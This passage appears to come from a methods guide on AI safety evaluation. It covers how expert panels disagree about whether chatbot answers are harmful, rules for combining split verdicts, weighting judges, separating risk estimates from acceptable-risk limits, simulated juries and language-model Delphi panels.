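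The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, instead of choosing a number from 1 to 5. The form also decided in advance the question that divided raters A and C. A chatbot that never says it is an AI gets "suboptimal but low potential for harm", whatever the clinician thinks of that rule. High agreement therefore shows that the clinicians could apply the rules, but not that they would have chosen them.

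All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so they may have agreed more than strangers would. They also received feedback on their agreement after each batch of 30 conversations. Still, in about 5% of all paired ratings, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm".

Other recent panels have also shown high agreement. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three specialists in AI safety evaluation gave the same label to 97.88% of responses before adjudication, though that figure doesn't correct for chance. The physicians who rated treatment options for Wu and colleagues mostly agreed, perhaps partly because they were told to ignore costs.

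Five experts in traditional Chinese medicine rated models' and doctors' answers in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026). The ICC for their average rating ranged from 0.75 for instructions on taking a remedy to 0.94 for the Western diagnosis. Those figures are equivalent to about 0.37 and 0.76 for a single rater, both higher than the ICC for any factor in the psychiatrists' study.

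Experts seem to find it harder to agree on tone and overall quality. In *MATRI* (2026), three maternal health experts had a weighted kappa of 0.45 for whether a chatbot's answers were correct but only 0.14 for how well it communicated. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six clinicians rated the overall quality of diabetes advice, and the single-rater ICC was 0.15 for the chatbot's answers and 0.05 for the clinicians' own. Diabetes has many measurable outcomes, so low agreement isn't limited to psychiatry. The breadth of the question may affect agreement as much as the raters' field does.

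### What ratings from the public add

Three raters are too few to show which kinds of people disagree. Larger studies can, but so far they have mostly used members of the public.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to treat disagreement about chatbot safety as information instead of error. Each conversation in DICES-350, the part of the dataset that Fleisig and colleagues used in their work on spammers, had 123 raters, while most datasets at the time had three to five. The raters were Americans of different ages and ethnic groups, and every conversation they rated included attempts to provoke the chatbot.

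A trust and safety expert at the company also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the public's majority verdict on 34% of conversations. The expert called the conversation unsafe and the public called it safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts may have recognised dangers that other people missed. But they also wrote the company's rating guidelines, and the safety questions covered matters such as promoting a brand or taking a political side, so some of the difference could come from company policy.

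*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on borderline cases. The researchers started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write eleven versions of each, from completely harmless to clearly harmful. Other models labelled the versions by the harmful actions, effects and human values involved. A search program picked 150 prompts that covered these features evenly. About 64% of them came from the middle three of the eleven levels. A hundred Americans rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

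People's ratings correlated with the intended harm levels at 0.59, and people disagreed most about prompts from the middle of the scale up to fairly harmful ones. Prompt features explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Ratings were higher for prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime, and lower for those involving psychological or social harm.

The raters' traits explained much less, about 2%, or 7% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. People who had encountered more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher ratings. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation had no clear effect on their own. Balancing a panel only by such traits will therefore miss most of the differences between its members.

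The individual differences were partly systematic, though. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a hundred of one person's ratings, its predictions of that person's other ratings were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 points when they gave it the group's average ratings instead. Part of that improvement probably comes from learning how strict each person is.

PluriHarms uses prompts chosen to be divisive, so it doesn't show how often people disagree about ordinary requests. Its raters also judged users' requests rather than a chatbot's answers. A specialist panel might disagree for different reasons, so an organiser still has to investigate those reasons.

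### Four causes and a test for each

The procedure below is a proposal. Before starting, the organiser should repeat some items without telling the experts, to rule out careless judging, because discussion can't explain a verdict that changes at random.

| Cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Rewrite the question, then have everyone rate again | Verdicts move together |
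| Different facts | Ask for estimates, share the evidence, ask again | Estimates and verdicts both move together |
| Different assumptions about the user or setting | Ask whom each reviewer pictured, then specify one person | Reviewers agree once they picture the same person |
| Different values | Carry out the other three tests | The disagreement survives all of them |

**Instructions** come first because they are the easiest to fix. Splitting a broad question into narrower ones often shows what raters disagree about. On the boundaries scale, the organiser could ask whether the answer says that it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional help, and whether it needed to do each. Raters A and C would probably agree on the first two and disagree on the third. *RubricsTree* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that narrower questions help. An automated judge of health advice agreed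 much better with physicians when it answered a set of yes-or-no questions than when it followed general principles, and the ICC rose from 0.29 to 0.88. This result compares a program with people, so it doesn't show that people would agree better with one another.

Rewriting the instructions can also hide a disagreement about values. If the organiser adds a rule that a missing disclaimer is never harmful, everybody will comply and the agreement statistics will improve, but rater C will still think the rule is wrong. The organiser should therefore record any rule that a reviewer objects to.

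Factual disagreements are easiest to test with numbers. Two doctors may both call a risk "low" when one means one in a hundred and the other means one in a million. The organiser can ask each reviewer privately how many of 10,000 people who follow an answer would come to harm, show everyone the same evidence, and then ask again. If the estimates converge but the reviewers still reach different verdicts, the facts weren't the cause. If the evidence is limited, the estimates may still differ, and the organiser then can't tell a factual disagreement from a difference in values.

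**Assumptions about the user** can greatly change a verdict. Rater B mentioned having to imagine who was receiving each answer, and said another psychiatrist might imagine somebody else. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score the same answers about health and money with and without a description of the user. For highly vulnerable users, scores fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with the description. Putting a few personal details in the user's message, so that the chatbot could adapt its answer, didn't close the gap. People might react less strongly than the model did, and the study didn't check its scores against human ratings.

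*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) found a similar effect in 5,657 real conversations from India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a quarter of the conversations that seemed low-risk in isolation became high-risk in light of what the user had revealed earlier. Between 11% and 14% looked safer instead, so extra context doesn't always make a judge stricter.

**Values** are inferred by ruling out the other explanations, so this is the weakest of the four tests. A disagreement may survive because the new instructions were still vague or the evidence didn't persuade anyone. The organiser can learn more by asking each reviewer what would change their mind. A reviewer who says "if the risk were ten times smaller" has named a threshold, which the organiser can compare with other people's. One who says that no figure would matter probably holds a principle, such as that a chatbot must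 never pass for a professional.

*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), a study in which crowd workers rated word pairs and online comments, offers some support for matching the remedy to the cause. Chen and Zhang measured how unsure individuals were about each item and how far apart their ratings were. They added context to items that left individuals unsure, and held discussions about items on which people differed to produce new guidelines. For the tenth of items with the most uncertainty, context reduced uncertainty by 21% to 26%. For the tenth with the most disagreement, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 11% to 22%. Adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2% to 4%, which is a reason not to apply every remedy to every item.

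Disputed items also tend to look less disputed when reviewers rate them again, even if nothing has changed. Suppose each of eight reviewers calls any answer in a batch harmful 30% of the time, more or less at random. Some answers will split the panel four to four, but when the reviewers rate those answers again, an average of only 2.4 reviewers will call each one harmful. The organiser can allow for this by having reviewers rate all the disputed items again, making changes for only a random half, and comparing the two halves.

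### The ladder

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to clean the gutters of a bungalow. The chatbot explains how to set a ladder on firm ground, scoop out the leaves and rinse the gutter with a hose. It doesn't suggest having somebody hold the ladder. Five of eight reviewers call the answer harmful. The organiser goes through the tests in order, with these invented results:

| Stage | Harmful | Not harmful |
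|---|---|---|
| First verdicts | 5 | 3 |
| After clearer instructions | 4 | 4 |
| After everyone sees the same injury figures | 3 | 5 |
| For a fit 35-year-old with a partner at home | 2 | 6 |
| For a 78-year-old with poor balance who lives alone | 8 | 0 |

One reviewer had answered yes to the form's only question, "Is this answer harmful?", because the answer didn't explain how to unblock a downpipe. The organiser rewrites the question to ask whether following the answer could cause an injury that a better answer would probably have prevented, and the reviewer changes their rating to "not harmful".

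Next, the reviewers estimate how many of 10,000 people who follow the answer will need hospital treatment. Their estimates range from 1 to 200. The organiser then shares figures suggesting that about 5 will, and that holding the ladder would prevent one of those injuries. After seeing them, the reviewer who had guessed 200 switches to the opposing view.

The organiser then asks which user the reviewers had pictured. Some had pictured a young homeowner and others a retired person alone in the house. When the organiser specifies the older user, all eight agree that the answer is harmful. The original item covered two different cases, and the set should include each as a separate item.

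Two reviewers still object to the answer for the 35-year-old. They accept the figures and picture the same person as the other six, but think a chatbot should always mention a precaution that takes one sentence. The other six think that adults know ladders are dangerous and don't need reminding. This looks like a difference in values, although whether adults need reminding is partly a factual question that an experiment could test. If the split remains after the experiment, the organiser should record it as two against six and not keep rewording the question until everyone agrees.

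With only one item, any single changed vote could be due to chance. An organiser would learn more from running the tests on twenty or thirty disputed items and counting how often each test reduced the disagreement.

### What expertise entitles a person to decide

An emergency doctor on the ladder panel probably knows more than the others about how often people fall and what a broken hip does to an older person's life. That knowledge may not justify giving the doctor more say over whether the warning belongs in the answer.

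A calculation separates the two questions. By the figures above, advice to have somebody hold the ladder prevents one injury for every 10,000 people who read it. The other 9,999 read a sentence that made no difference to them. If that is the only downside, the sentence is worth including if one injury is at least 10,000 times as bad as reading a needless sentence. The doctor can correct the figure of one in 10,000, but can't use medical training to work out how many needless sentences are as bad as a broken hip.

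Most people would include the sentence about the ladder. The choice is much harder when a warning can itself do serious harm. If a chatbot gives a crisis line number to everyone who mentions feeling low, it may reach someone in danger, but it may also drive away people who wanted to talk. Jafari and colleagues point out that different people are harmed in each case. Pushing users towards professional care too readily may hurt those who can't get it, while doing so too rarely may hurt people in an acute crisis. A psychiatrist can estimate the size of both groups. But how much harm to one group is acceptable to protect the other is a question of fairness, and patients, carers and peer support workers should be heard on it too.

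Specialists' factual judgments can be unreliable too. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance. Specialists may also see an unrepresentative sample of cases. For example, an emergency doctor treats people who fell off ladders but doesn't see the thousands who cleaned their gutters safely.

The organiser can reflect this division in the form by asking specialists for the probability of each outcome and a wider group how much risk is acceptable. The psychiatrists' ratings suggest that asking for separate ratings isn't enough. Their scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, partly because an answer with nothing harmful in it scores 5 on both. Raters would find it harder to rely on a general impression if they had to give a number of people per 10,000.

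There is a good argument for deferring to professional norms even on questions of value. A clinical guideline may reflect years of comparing cases, learning from mistakes and consulting patients, whereas a newly recruited panel may spend a minute on each item. Professionals also have to answer to regulators and courts for how they apply their norms. Someone who asks a medical question may reasonably expect medical standards, and the organiser of a safety set has no obvious right to replace them. Bentley and colleagues wrote their rules using clinical guidelines and advice from professional and advocacy groups, then invited public comments, including from people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. Those rules have a better claim to authority than any three raters' personal standards.

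That argument is strongest when the norm was written for a situation like the one in the test, but many norms weren't. Jafari and colleagues note that existing mental health guidelines assume a clinician who looks after a patient over time, not a chatbot that sends one reply to a stranger. If a clinician says nothing out of caution and that turns out to be a mistake, they can call the patient the next day. Professional norms can also protect the profession, for example by recommending a referral because it is easier to defend in court.

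A reasonable default is to follow a published norm where it clearly covers the case, name it in the rubric, and let reviewers record objections. If no norm fits, or members of the same profession still disagree after the first three tests, the organiser has no professional standard to defer to. Adding more specialists might show how the profession is divided, but it wouldn't entitle the larger group to decide for everyone else.

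## Combining conflicting verdicts on harm

Some disagreement usually remains after an organiser has ruled out careless judges, unclear questions and factual mistakes. Two of the eight reviewers still objected to the advice about the ladder. A benchmark has to report how often a model fails, so it needs a rule for combining split verdicts, and the choice of rule can change the reported failure rate severalfold.

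Suppose three experts judge 100 chatbot answers about medicines. Expert A flags 10 as harmful. Expert B flags those 10 and 10 more. Expert C flags all of B's 20 and another 20. The organiser has given A, B and C weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15.

| Rule | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful only if all three say so | 10% |
| Weighted vote: harmful if the experts who flag it hold more than half the weight | 10% |
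| Weighted mean of the three experts' rates | 17% |
| Majority vote | 20% |
| Plain mean of the three rates | 23% |
| Harmful if anyone says so | 40% |
| A senior adjudicator settles the 30 disputed answers | 10% to 40% |

The rule for combining verdicts also matters in practice. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Korean safety prompts, using two language models as judges. On prompts about specifically Korean risks, the average rate of harmful answers was 30.9% if either judge's flag was enough and 13.8% if both had to agree. On prompts about general risks, the reported rank correlation (a Kendall's tau of 0.52) implies that about 16 of the 66 pairs of models swap places when the rule changes from "either" to "both". The safest and least safe models stayed the same, but the swaps conflict with Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the rule affects only the size of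 the rates and not the order of the models.

### What each rule assumes

**Mean and median.** Suppose three experts grade two answers on the four-level scale that Yu and colleagues used for teenagers' mental health, where 3 is the most severe. The first answer gets 0, 0 and 3, and the second gets 1, 1 and 1. Both have a mean level of 1. If the organiser first converts the levels to the elicited weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the means are 0.33 and 0.10, so the first answer looks worse. The median levels are 0 and 1, so by that measure the second answer looks worse.

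Averaging the levels makes sense only if the steps between them are equal, and averaging the weights makes sense only if the weights are well chosen. The median requires neither condition, but it doesn't reflect the view of a lone expert who expected a disaster. An expert whose honest rating is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating, but would raise the mean.

**Majority vote** works well if each answer has a correct verdict, each judge is right more often than not, and the judges make their mistakes independently. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time will then reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time.

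Majority voting loses its benefit when judges make the same mistakes. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) tested six language models as reviewers. When they all saw a message with the wrong label, the average reviewer flagged 87.5% of the harmless items, and the majority vote flagged all of them. Human experts may be harder to sway, but a misleading briefing could affect a whole panel in the same way.

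A majority can also reflect a shared outlook. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), an author and two independent clinicians judged the same 50 model responses. The author considered 54% appropriate, and the clinicians 52% and 70%. The majority judged 54% appropriate, because the author and the stricter clinician agreed closely. The paper therefore sensibly treats the majority as secondary and compares its automated judges with each clinician separately.

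*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of posts labelled as hateful or offensive, argues that a majority label presents a value judgment as fact. Its results suggest that models trained on such labels become overconfident about posts people disagree about. The study covers only one dataset, with three annotators per post, so some two-to-one splits may mean only that an annotator misread the post.

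Three-person majorities also depend heavily on who is on the panel. If six of ten experts would flag an answer, a third of the possible three-person panels drawn from those ten would pass it.

In a weighted vote among three judges, a judge with more than half the weight decides every verdict, as A does. If every judge has less than half, any two can outvote the third, so the result is the same as a simple majority vote. Weights of 0.49, 0.26 and 0.25 therefore have the same effect as equal weights, but raising the first to 0.51 makes the other two judges irrelevant. Larger panels allow arrangements between these two, so the organiser should check which combinations of judges can win.

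**Senior adjudicator.** An adjudicator is useful for catching misreadings. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a process in which software flags items whose scores differ widely and people review them again. If the dispute is about values, though, the adjudicator's standard decides all 30 disputed answers. The failure rate will be 10% if the adjudicator thinks like A and 40% if the adjudicator thinks like C. The adjudicator also never sees the 70 answers on which the experts agree, so any mistakes the experts share go uncorrected.

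Labeling an answer harmful if any judge flags it suits situations where missing a harm is much worse than a false alarm, but false alarms become more common as the panel grows. If each judge independently flags 5% of harmless answers by mistake, a panel of three will label 14% of them harmful, and a panel of ten will label 40%. Requiring unanimity means that larger panels miss more harmful answers. If each judge independently notices 90% of harmful answers, a panel of three will unanimously flag 73% of them, and a panel of ten will flag only 35%.

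One unreliable judge can also ruin the result if a single unsafe rating is enough to fail an answer. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), three physicians rated medical answers. In one set of 66 answers, this rule gave a failure rate of 12.1%, compared with 9.1% by majority vote. But in an earlier set of 90, one physician had labelled 87.8% of the answers unsafe, so the failure rate under this rule would have been at least that high. The researchers excluded that physician's ratings for the set. A single unsafe rating is often more useful as a reason to review an answer again than as a final verdict.

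Even teams working on similar problems choose opposite rules. Wu and colleagues lower an error by one tier unless all three physicians call it severe. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also uses the World Health Organization's definitions of harm, but takes the more severe label when two clinicians disagree. A recommendation that split the raters between "moderate" and "severe" would therefore count as moderate in the first study and severe in the second.

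The organiser can report **separate scores**, such as a failure rate of 10% by A's standard, 20% by B's and 40% by C's. If the panel contains recognisable schools of thought, each school can have its own score. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark that covers several countries and languages, does something similar by place. Three bilingual people who have lived in a place judge each answer written for that place. They give separate verdicts on safety and cultural appropriateness, and can answer "unsure" on safety. A school with only one member is a problem, as it was with the three psychiatrists.

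**The whole distribution.** In the example, 60 answers have no flags, 20 have one, 10 have two and 10 have three. Publishing these counts lets readers apply any of the unweighted voting rules themselves. It also shows differences that an average doesn't. Suppose all three experts flag the same 20 of one model's 100 answers, but each flags a different 20 of another model's, with no overlap. Both models have an average failure rate of 20%. By majority vote, the first fails 20% of the time and the second never fails. If one flag is enough, the first still fails 20% of the time, but the second fails 60% of the time. A developer who receives the distribution still has to choose a rule when deciding which answers to fix.

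### Whether to weight verdicts by performance

Suppose A earned the weight of 0.6 by doing best on seed questions about how often medicines injure people. Whether that weight should apply to A's harm verdicts depends on why the three experts disagree, and their 100 sets of verdicts have at least two possible explanations.

Experts can agree about the risks of an answer and still disagree about whether it is harmful. For example, experts A, B and C might agree on how many users each of 100 answers would send to hospital. A calls an answer harmful if it would send more than 100 of every 10,000 users there, B if it would send more than 10, and C if it would send more than 1. A therefore labels 10 of the answers harmful, B labels 20 and C labels 40. If A has more weight than B and C combined, a weighted vote would make A's limit the limit for everybody. But A earned that weight by estimating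 how many people get hurt, which is no evidence of being better at deciding how many is too many.

In the other explanation, all three experts would accept up to 10 visits, but A expects the fewest injuries and C the most. They then disagree about facts, so A's track record is relevant and it makes sense to give A more weight. The organiser can't tell from yes-or-no verdicts which explanation is right.

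When experts give estimates, researchers can test which way of combining them works best. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, reviewed the methods and found no established theory of how experts' opinions should be combined. Researchers instead compare the methods by predictive accuracy. That requires a known outcome, and no later event will show how many hospital visits are acceptable.

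Equal weights aren't neutral either, as a defender of performance weights could point out. On a panel of eight doctors and two patients, equal weights give doctors 80% of the say, and no test has shown that this is fair. The remedy is to choose the panel's make-up openly and justify the choice. Weighting members by their scores on a test of a different skill doesn't make the result any fairer.

Another possible reply is that some people are better at moral judgment because they are more careful or consistent. An organiser could measure consistency without an answer key and weight the judges by it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a study of the human ratings that developers use to train models, found that more consistent annotators also rated content as more harmful on average. Careful people may notice more harm, or strict people may find it easier to be consistent. Either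 way, weighting these annotators by consistency would have applied a stricter standard of harm, even though it looks like a technical correction.

Performance weighting also often gives one expert all the weight. That can be reasonable for an estimate if the expert is well calibrated, but for harm verdicts it would make one person's tolerance of risk the standard for a public benchmark.

Organisers should therefore not apply performance weights to harm verdicts. They can still exclude a judge for carelessness if they have evidence beyond how strict the judge's verdicts are. The physician whose ratings the researchers excluded had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90 answers and had called only 5.8% of another set unsafe. That physician had also flagged none of the cut-off answers, while the other two physicians flagged 17 and 19 of them.

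### Estimates from specialists, limits from a policy

Risk analysts suggest separating the two questions. In a well-known example from 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones. They said the new bullets would stop an attacker more reliably, while civil liberties and minority groups said the bullets would cause worse injuries. Each side found ballistics experts to support it, and the experts ended up arguing about policy.

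The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman first asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and the answers were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three points without saying which one the city should buy. Hammond and Adelman weighted the three points equally and found a bullet that was better than the standard one on all of them, and the city adopted it. The equal weights were a value judgment, since different weights might have favoured another of the new bullets, but no weights could have made the standard bullet better than the one they recommended.

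An organiser of a safety set could divide the work in a similar way:

1. Specialists estimate how many of 10,000 people who follow an answer will suffer each physical outcome, such as a night in hospital, a permanent injury or death. The organiser combines their estimates, using performance weights if the seed questions justify them.
2. A published policy or a broader panel sets the highest acceptable number for each outcome, before anybody sees how the models did.
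3. The organiser counts an answer as harmful if any estimate is above its limit.

Suppose experts A, B and C estimate that an answer will lead to 2, 6 and 20 hospital visits per 10,000 users. The performance-weighted average is 5.7, and the equally weighted average is 9.3. The answer is harmful under both averages if the limit is 5, and acceptable under both if the limit is 10. The choice of weights affects the verdict only if the limit is between 5.7 and 9.3.

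Safety engineers already work in a similar way. Yu and colleagues explain that engineers express acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure. Those targets apply to a whole system, whereas the limits here apply to single answers. To estimate the total harm a chatbot does, the organiser would also need to know how often users ask each question.

The members of a broader panel will disagree about the limit too. Suppose nine people propose limits of 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 hospital visits. The median is 5, while the mean is about 22, mostly because of the two highest proposals. The median is the better choice here because exaggerated proposals have little effect on it. Using it still overrules the people who wanted a limit of 1, so the organiser should also publish the failure rate at limits of 1 and 20.

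The panel needs to know the drawbacks of a strict limit, such as how many useful answers a chatbot would have to withhold. It should also include people who would bear the risks. A team that can't afford a panel can adopt a limit from a professional guideline or regulation and name the source. The team shouldn't let the developer set the limit after seeing the scores, because the developer could then choose one that its model passes.

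### Where facts and values mix

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate facts from values this neatly. Heather Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that scientists need values even in the internal stages of their reasoning. Suppose three case reports suggest that two common drugs interact dangerously. A pharmacist who has to say whether the interaction is real must decide whether three reports are enough evidence. They may be enough if missing a real interaction would be a disaster, but the pharmacist may want more if a false warning would stop thousands of people taking a drug they need.

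Asking for a probability removes much of this problem. The pharmacist can give a 30% chance that the interaction is real and let others decide whether that justifies a warning. But the pharmacist still has to choose which reports to trust and which studies to count, and concern about either mistake could influence those choices. An organiser can reduce this influence by asking several specialists with different concerns for a probability and a list of the evidence they left out.

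Severity is also only partly factual. A doctor can say how long an injury lasts and what the patient will no longer be able to do, but whether losing a finger is worse than a year of panic attacks is a value judgment. The specialists should therefore describe each outcome in measurable terms, and the policy should state how the outcomes compare.

The split works worst for harms that people can't describe without judging them. Suppose a lonely user says goodbye, and the chatbot replies that it will be sad all evening. Researchers can measure whether such replies keep people online longer, but measurement alone can't settle whether a reply is manipulative, degrading or stigmatising. For such items, specialists can present evidence about effects, but a broad panel should give the verdict, weighting its members equally and recording dissents.

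Hardly any outcomes exist to check estimates of catastrophic misuse against, and an expert who is very worried about weapons might give a high estimate partly to make sure that the answer fails. The organiser should therefore treat performance weights on such estimates as weakly supported.

*Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* concludes that a sharp line between science and values cannot be maintained, and recommends that scientists be open about how values may affect their reasoning. *Values in Time Discounting*, which concerns how climate economists value the future, defends a weaker distinction, arguing that it can still help to separate scientific judgments from ethical ones even if facts and values are often entangled.

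The organiser of a safety set only needs the weaker distinction, that estimating injuries and choosing a limit are different enough to give to different people. The specialists' numbers don't have to be free of values. The two tasks are clearly different enough in the case of an overdose, but mostly not in the case of a manipulative goodbye.

### Simulated juries

Some researchers keep disagreement in the score by predicting how particular people would vote. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed such a system for toxic online comments. A moderator first decides who should be on the jury, such as six women and six men with a certain mix of ethnic groups and political views. The system then works as follows:

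1. It picks people who fit that description from those who rated comments in its training data.
2. It predicts how each of them would rate a new comment, based on their earlier ratings, their background and the text.
3. It averages the predictions to get the jury's verdict.
4. It repeats this with many other juries that fit the same description and takes the median result.

The moderator also sees what share of the juries reached the same verdict. If 85% call a comment toxic, the result depends less on the particular jurors than if 55% do. The system can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

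The training data came from 17,280 people who rated 107,620 comments from 0 to 4. On new comments, predictions of individuals' ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts one rating for everybody. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given people's backgrounds but not their individual rating histories had an error of 0.81, so about two thirds of the overall improvement came from information about individuals. A jury's demographic make-up therefore leaves out much of the disagreement among its members.

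Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-white members. Using these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The moderators' choice of jury was therefore an important policy decision. With a standard classifier, that decision would have been built in and left unstated.

The average error of 0.61 in simulated jurors' ratings is large when a rating of 1 is enough for a comment to count as toxic. The people being simulated never saw the comment and can't explain or reconsider the votes attributed to them. Taking the median of many juries protects against errors about a few jurors, but not against an error that affects most of them.

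Later work has tried other ways to represent individuals. Ivey and colleagues' 2025 model estimates an answer key for each group. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* introduces models that represent each annotator's safety rules in a form people can read. These models predicted more than 80% of the labels given by language models acting as annotators, and also predicted how annotators would respond to edited text. They could show an organiser, for example, that one reviewer flags every answer without a disclaimer. Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 a model-written profile of each person's values, based on that person's ratings. Its predictions were off by about 23 points out of 100, slightly more than when it was given the ratings themselves, so examples of a person's verdicts seem to be a slightly better guide than a description of their values.

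A "jury" can also be a panel of language models. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses one to score medical answers, and produced 99,715 scores for 2,849 responses. The models give their own verdicts and don't represent particular people, so such a jury doesn't necessarily reflect any community's views.

A panel of eight toxicologists is far too small to train a system like Gordon's, but its organiser has real votes and can apply the same ideas to them. The organiser can state the panel's make-up, calculate how many smaller panels drawn from it would reach the same verdict, and report how many votes would have to change to reverse that verdict.

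### Reporting the result

An organiser should choose the main rule before running the models, then report the results of the others alongside it. For the 100 answers, the summary could read:

Three experts judged 100 answers. All three flagged 10, two flagged another 10, and only one flagged another 20. The failure rate is 20% by majority vote, the rule we chose in advance. It would be 10% if all three had to agree and 40% if one flag were enough.

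Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a confidence interval. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval around a result of 20% extends about eight percentage points in each direction. The choice of rule for combining verdicts therefore causes more uncertainty here than the small number of answers does, and writing more items wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from that choice.

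The organiser can then leave out each judge in turn, as with item writers:

| Judge left out | Mean of the remaining rates | All remaining judges agree | At least one remaining judge flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23% | 10% | 40% |
| A | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| C | 15% | 10% | 20% |

C alone accounts for half of the 40%, and A alone keeps the unanimous rate at 10% instead of 20%. Neither is necessarily wrong, but readers should know how much each one affects these rates.

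If the purpose is to compare models, the organiser should also check whether the choice of rule changes their ranking. Suppose A and B flag the same 15 of a second model's answers, and C flags those and 5 more. The second model's failure rate is 15% under unanimity, 15% by majority and 20% if one flag is enough. It looks worse than the first model under unanimity (15% against 10%) and better under the other two rules. The gap under unanimity is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap when one flag is enough (20% against 40%) probably isn't.

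Comparisons sometimes hold up even when judges disagree about individual answers. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) compared single models with councils, in which several models discuss a case. Agreement was moderate on whether an answer was harmful (kappa 0.60) and lower on severity (0.37). Yet when the researchers repeated the analysis with a different judge, all the findings kept their direction, significance and size. Councils still had lower rates of harm, by 9 to 18 percentage points depending on the type of model. That comparison is therefore more trustworthy than any single harm rate.

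The description of the panel should include the judges' fields, employers and countries, how the organiser found them, and how many took part in each verdict. If interviews or repeated patterns show that judges applied different standards, for example on whether a chatbot must always mention that it is an AI, the organiser should list those standards too. The description should also include who set any limit on acceptable risk, and when.

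Dissenting judges should be able to publish a short explanation, anonymously if they prefer. Suppose C flagged 14 of the 20 extra answers because the chatbot recommended a painkiller without asking about alcohol. For most users, a clinic might accept the majority's view that the warning on the packet is enough. A clinic that treats people with alcohol dependence would have good reason to use C's failure rate instead.

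## Using language models where experts are scarce

Few people understand both how an attack works and what an AI system adds to it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked 43 cybersecurity experts to help estimate how AI would change ransomware attacks on small businesses, and nine accepted. Each expert could have to give 50 estimates, with ranges and written reasons, and then take part in a second round. The researchers used human experts for only one of their nine attack scenarios and had a language model play the experts for the other eight.

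Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues drew on thought that meaningful estimates required people with both kinds of knowledge. They suggested that skilled general forecasters might replace some specialists, but doubted that this would work for highly technical questions.

An organiser could use a language model as a simulated expert who estimates quantities, or as an automated judge that applies experts' standards to thousands of answers. Each use needs separate evidence that it works, because some estimates can be checked against known answers but judgements about harm cannot.

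### Simulated panels

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, had language models play every role in a Delphi study. They gave one model five personas, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Each simulated expert reads the evidence and gives an estimate with reasons, without seeing the others' answers.
2. The model, acting as a mediator, summarises the range of estimates and the main arguments without naming anyone.
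3. Each simulated expert reads the summary and revises or confirms its estimate.
4. The program averages the final estimates.

A three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with simulated experts in about 11 minutes, at a cost of $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

Nobody can observe most of the quantities that such panels estimate, so Lorenz and Fritz proposed three indirect tests. The panel should do well on similar quantities with known answers, its estimates should improve when it gets relevant evidence, and they should resemble those of human experts. Lorenz and Fritz would reject a panel that failed either of the first two tests, but treat resemblance to human experts only as supporting evidence.

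For the test with known answers, they took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI agent's success rate at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. The estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.87 to 0.95, and at 0.91 to 0.98 in a revised version of the paper. This is impressive, although part of the task was easy, since on one benchmark the average success rate for each type of task gave a correlation of 0.79. Judging by the number of calls to the models, this test probably used a single round of estimates, so it doesn't show whether the discussion helped.

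Lorenz and Fritz call this a test of calibration, but a panel that doubled every true rate would still get a perfect correlation. The simulated experts did much worse on the kind of calibration that Cooke's Classical Model measures. Their stated ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. An organiser has some reason to use such a panel for single best estimates, but not for trustworthy ranges.

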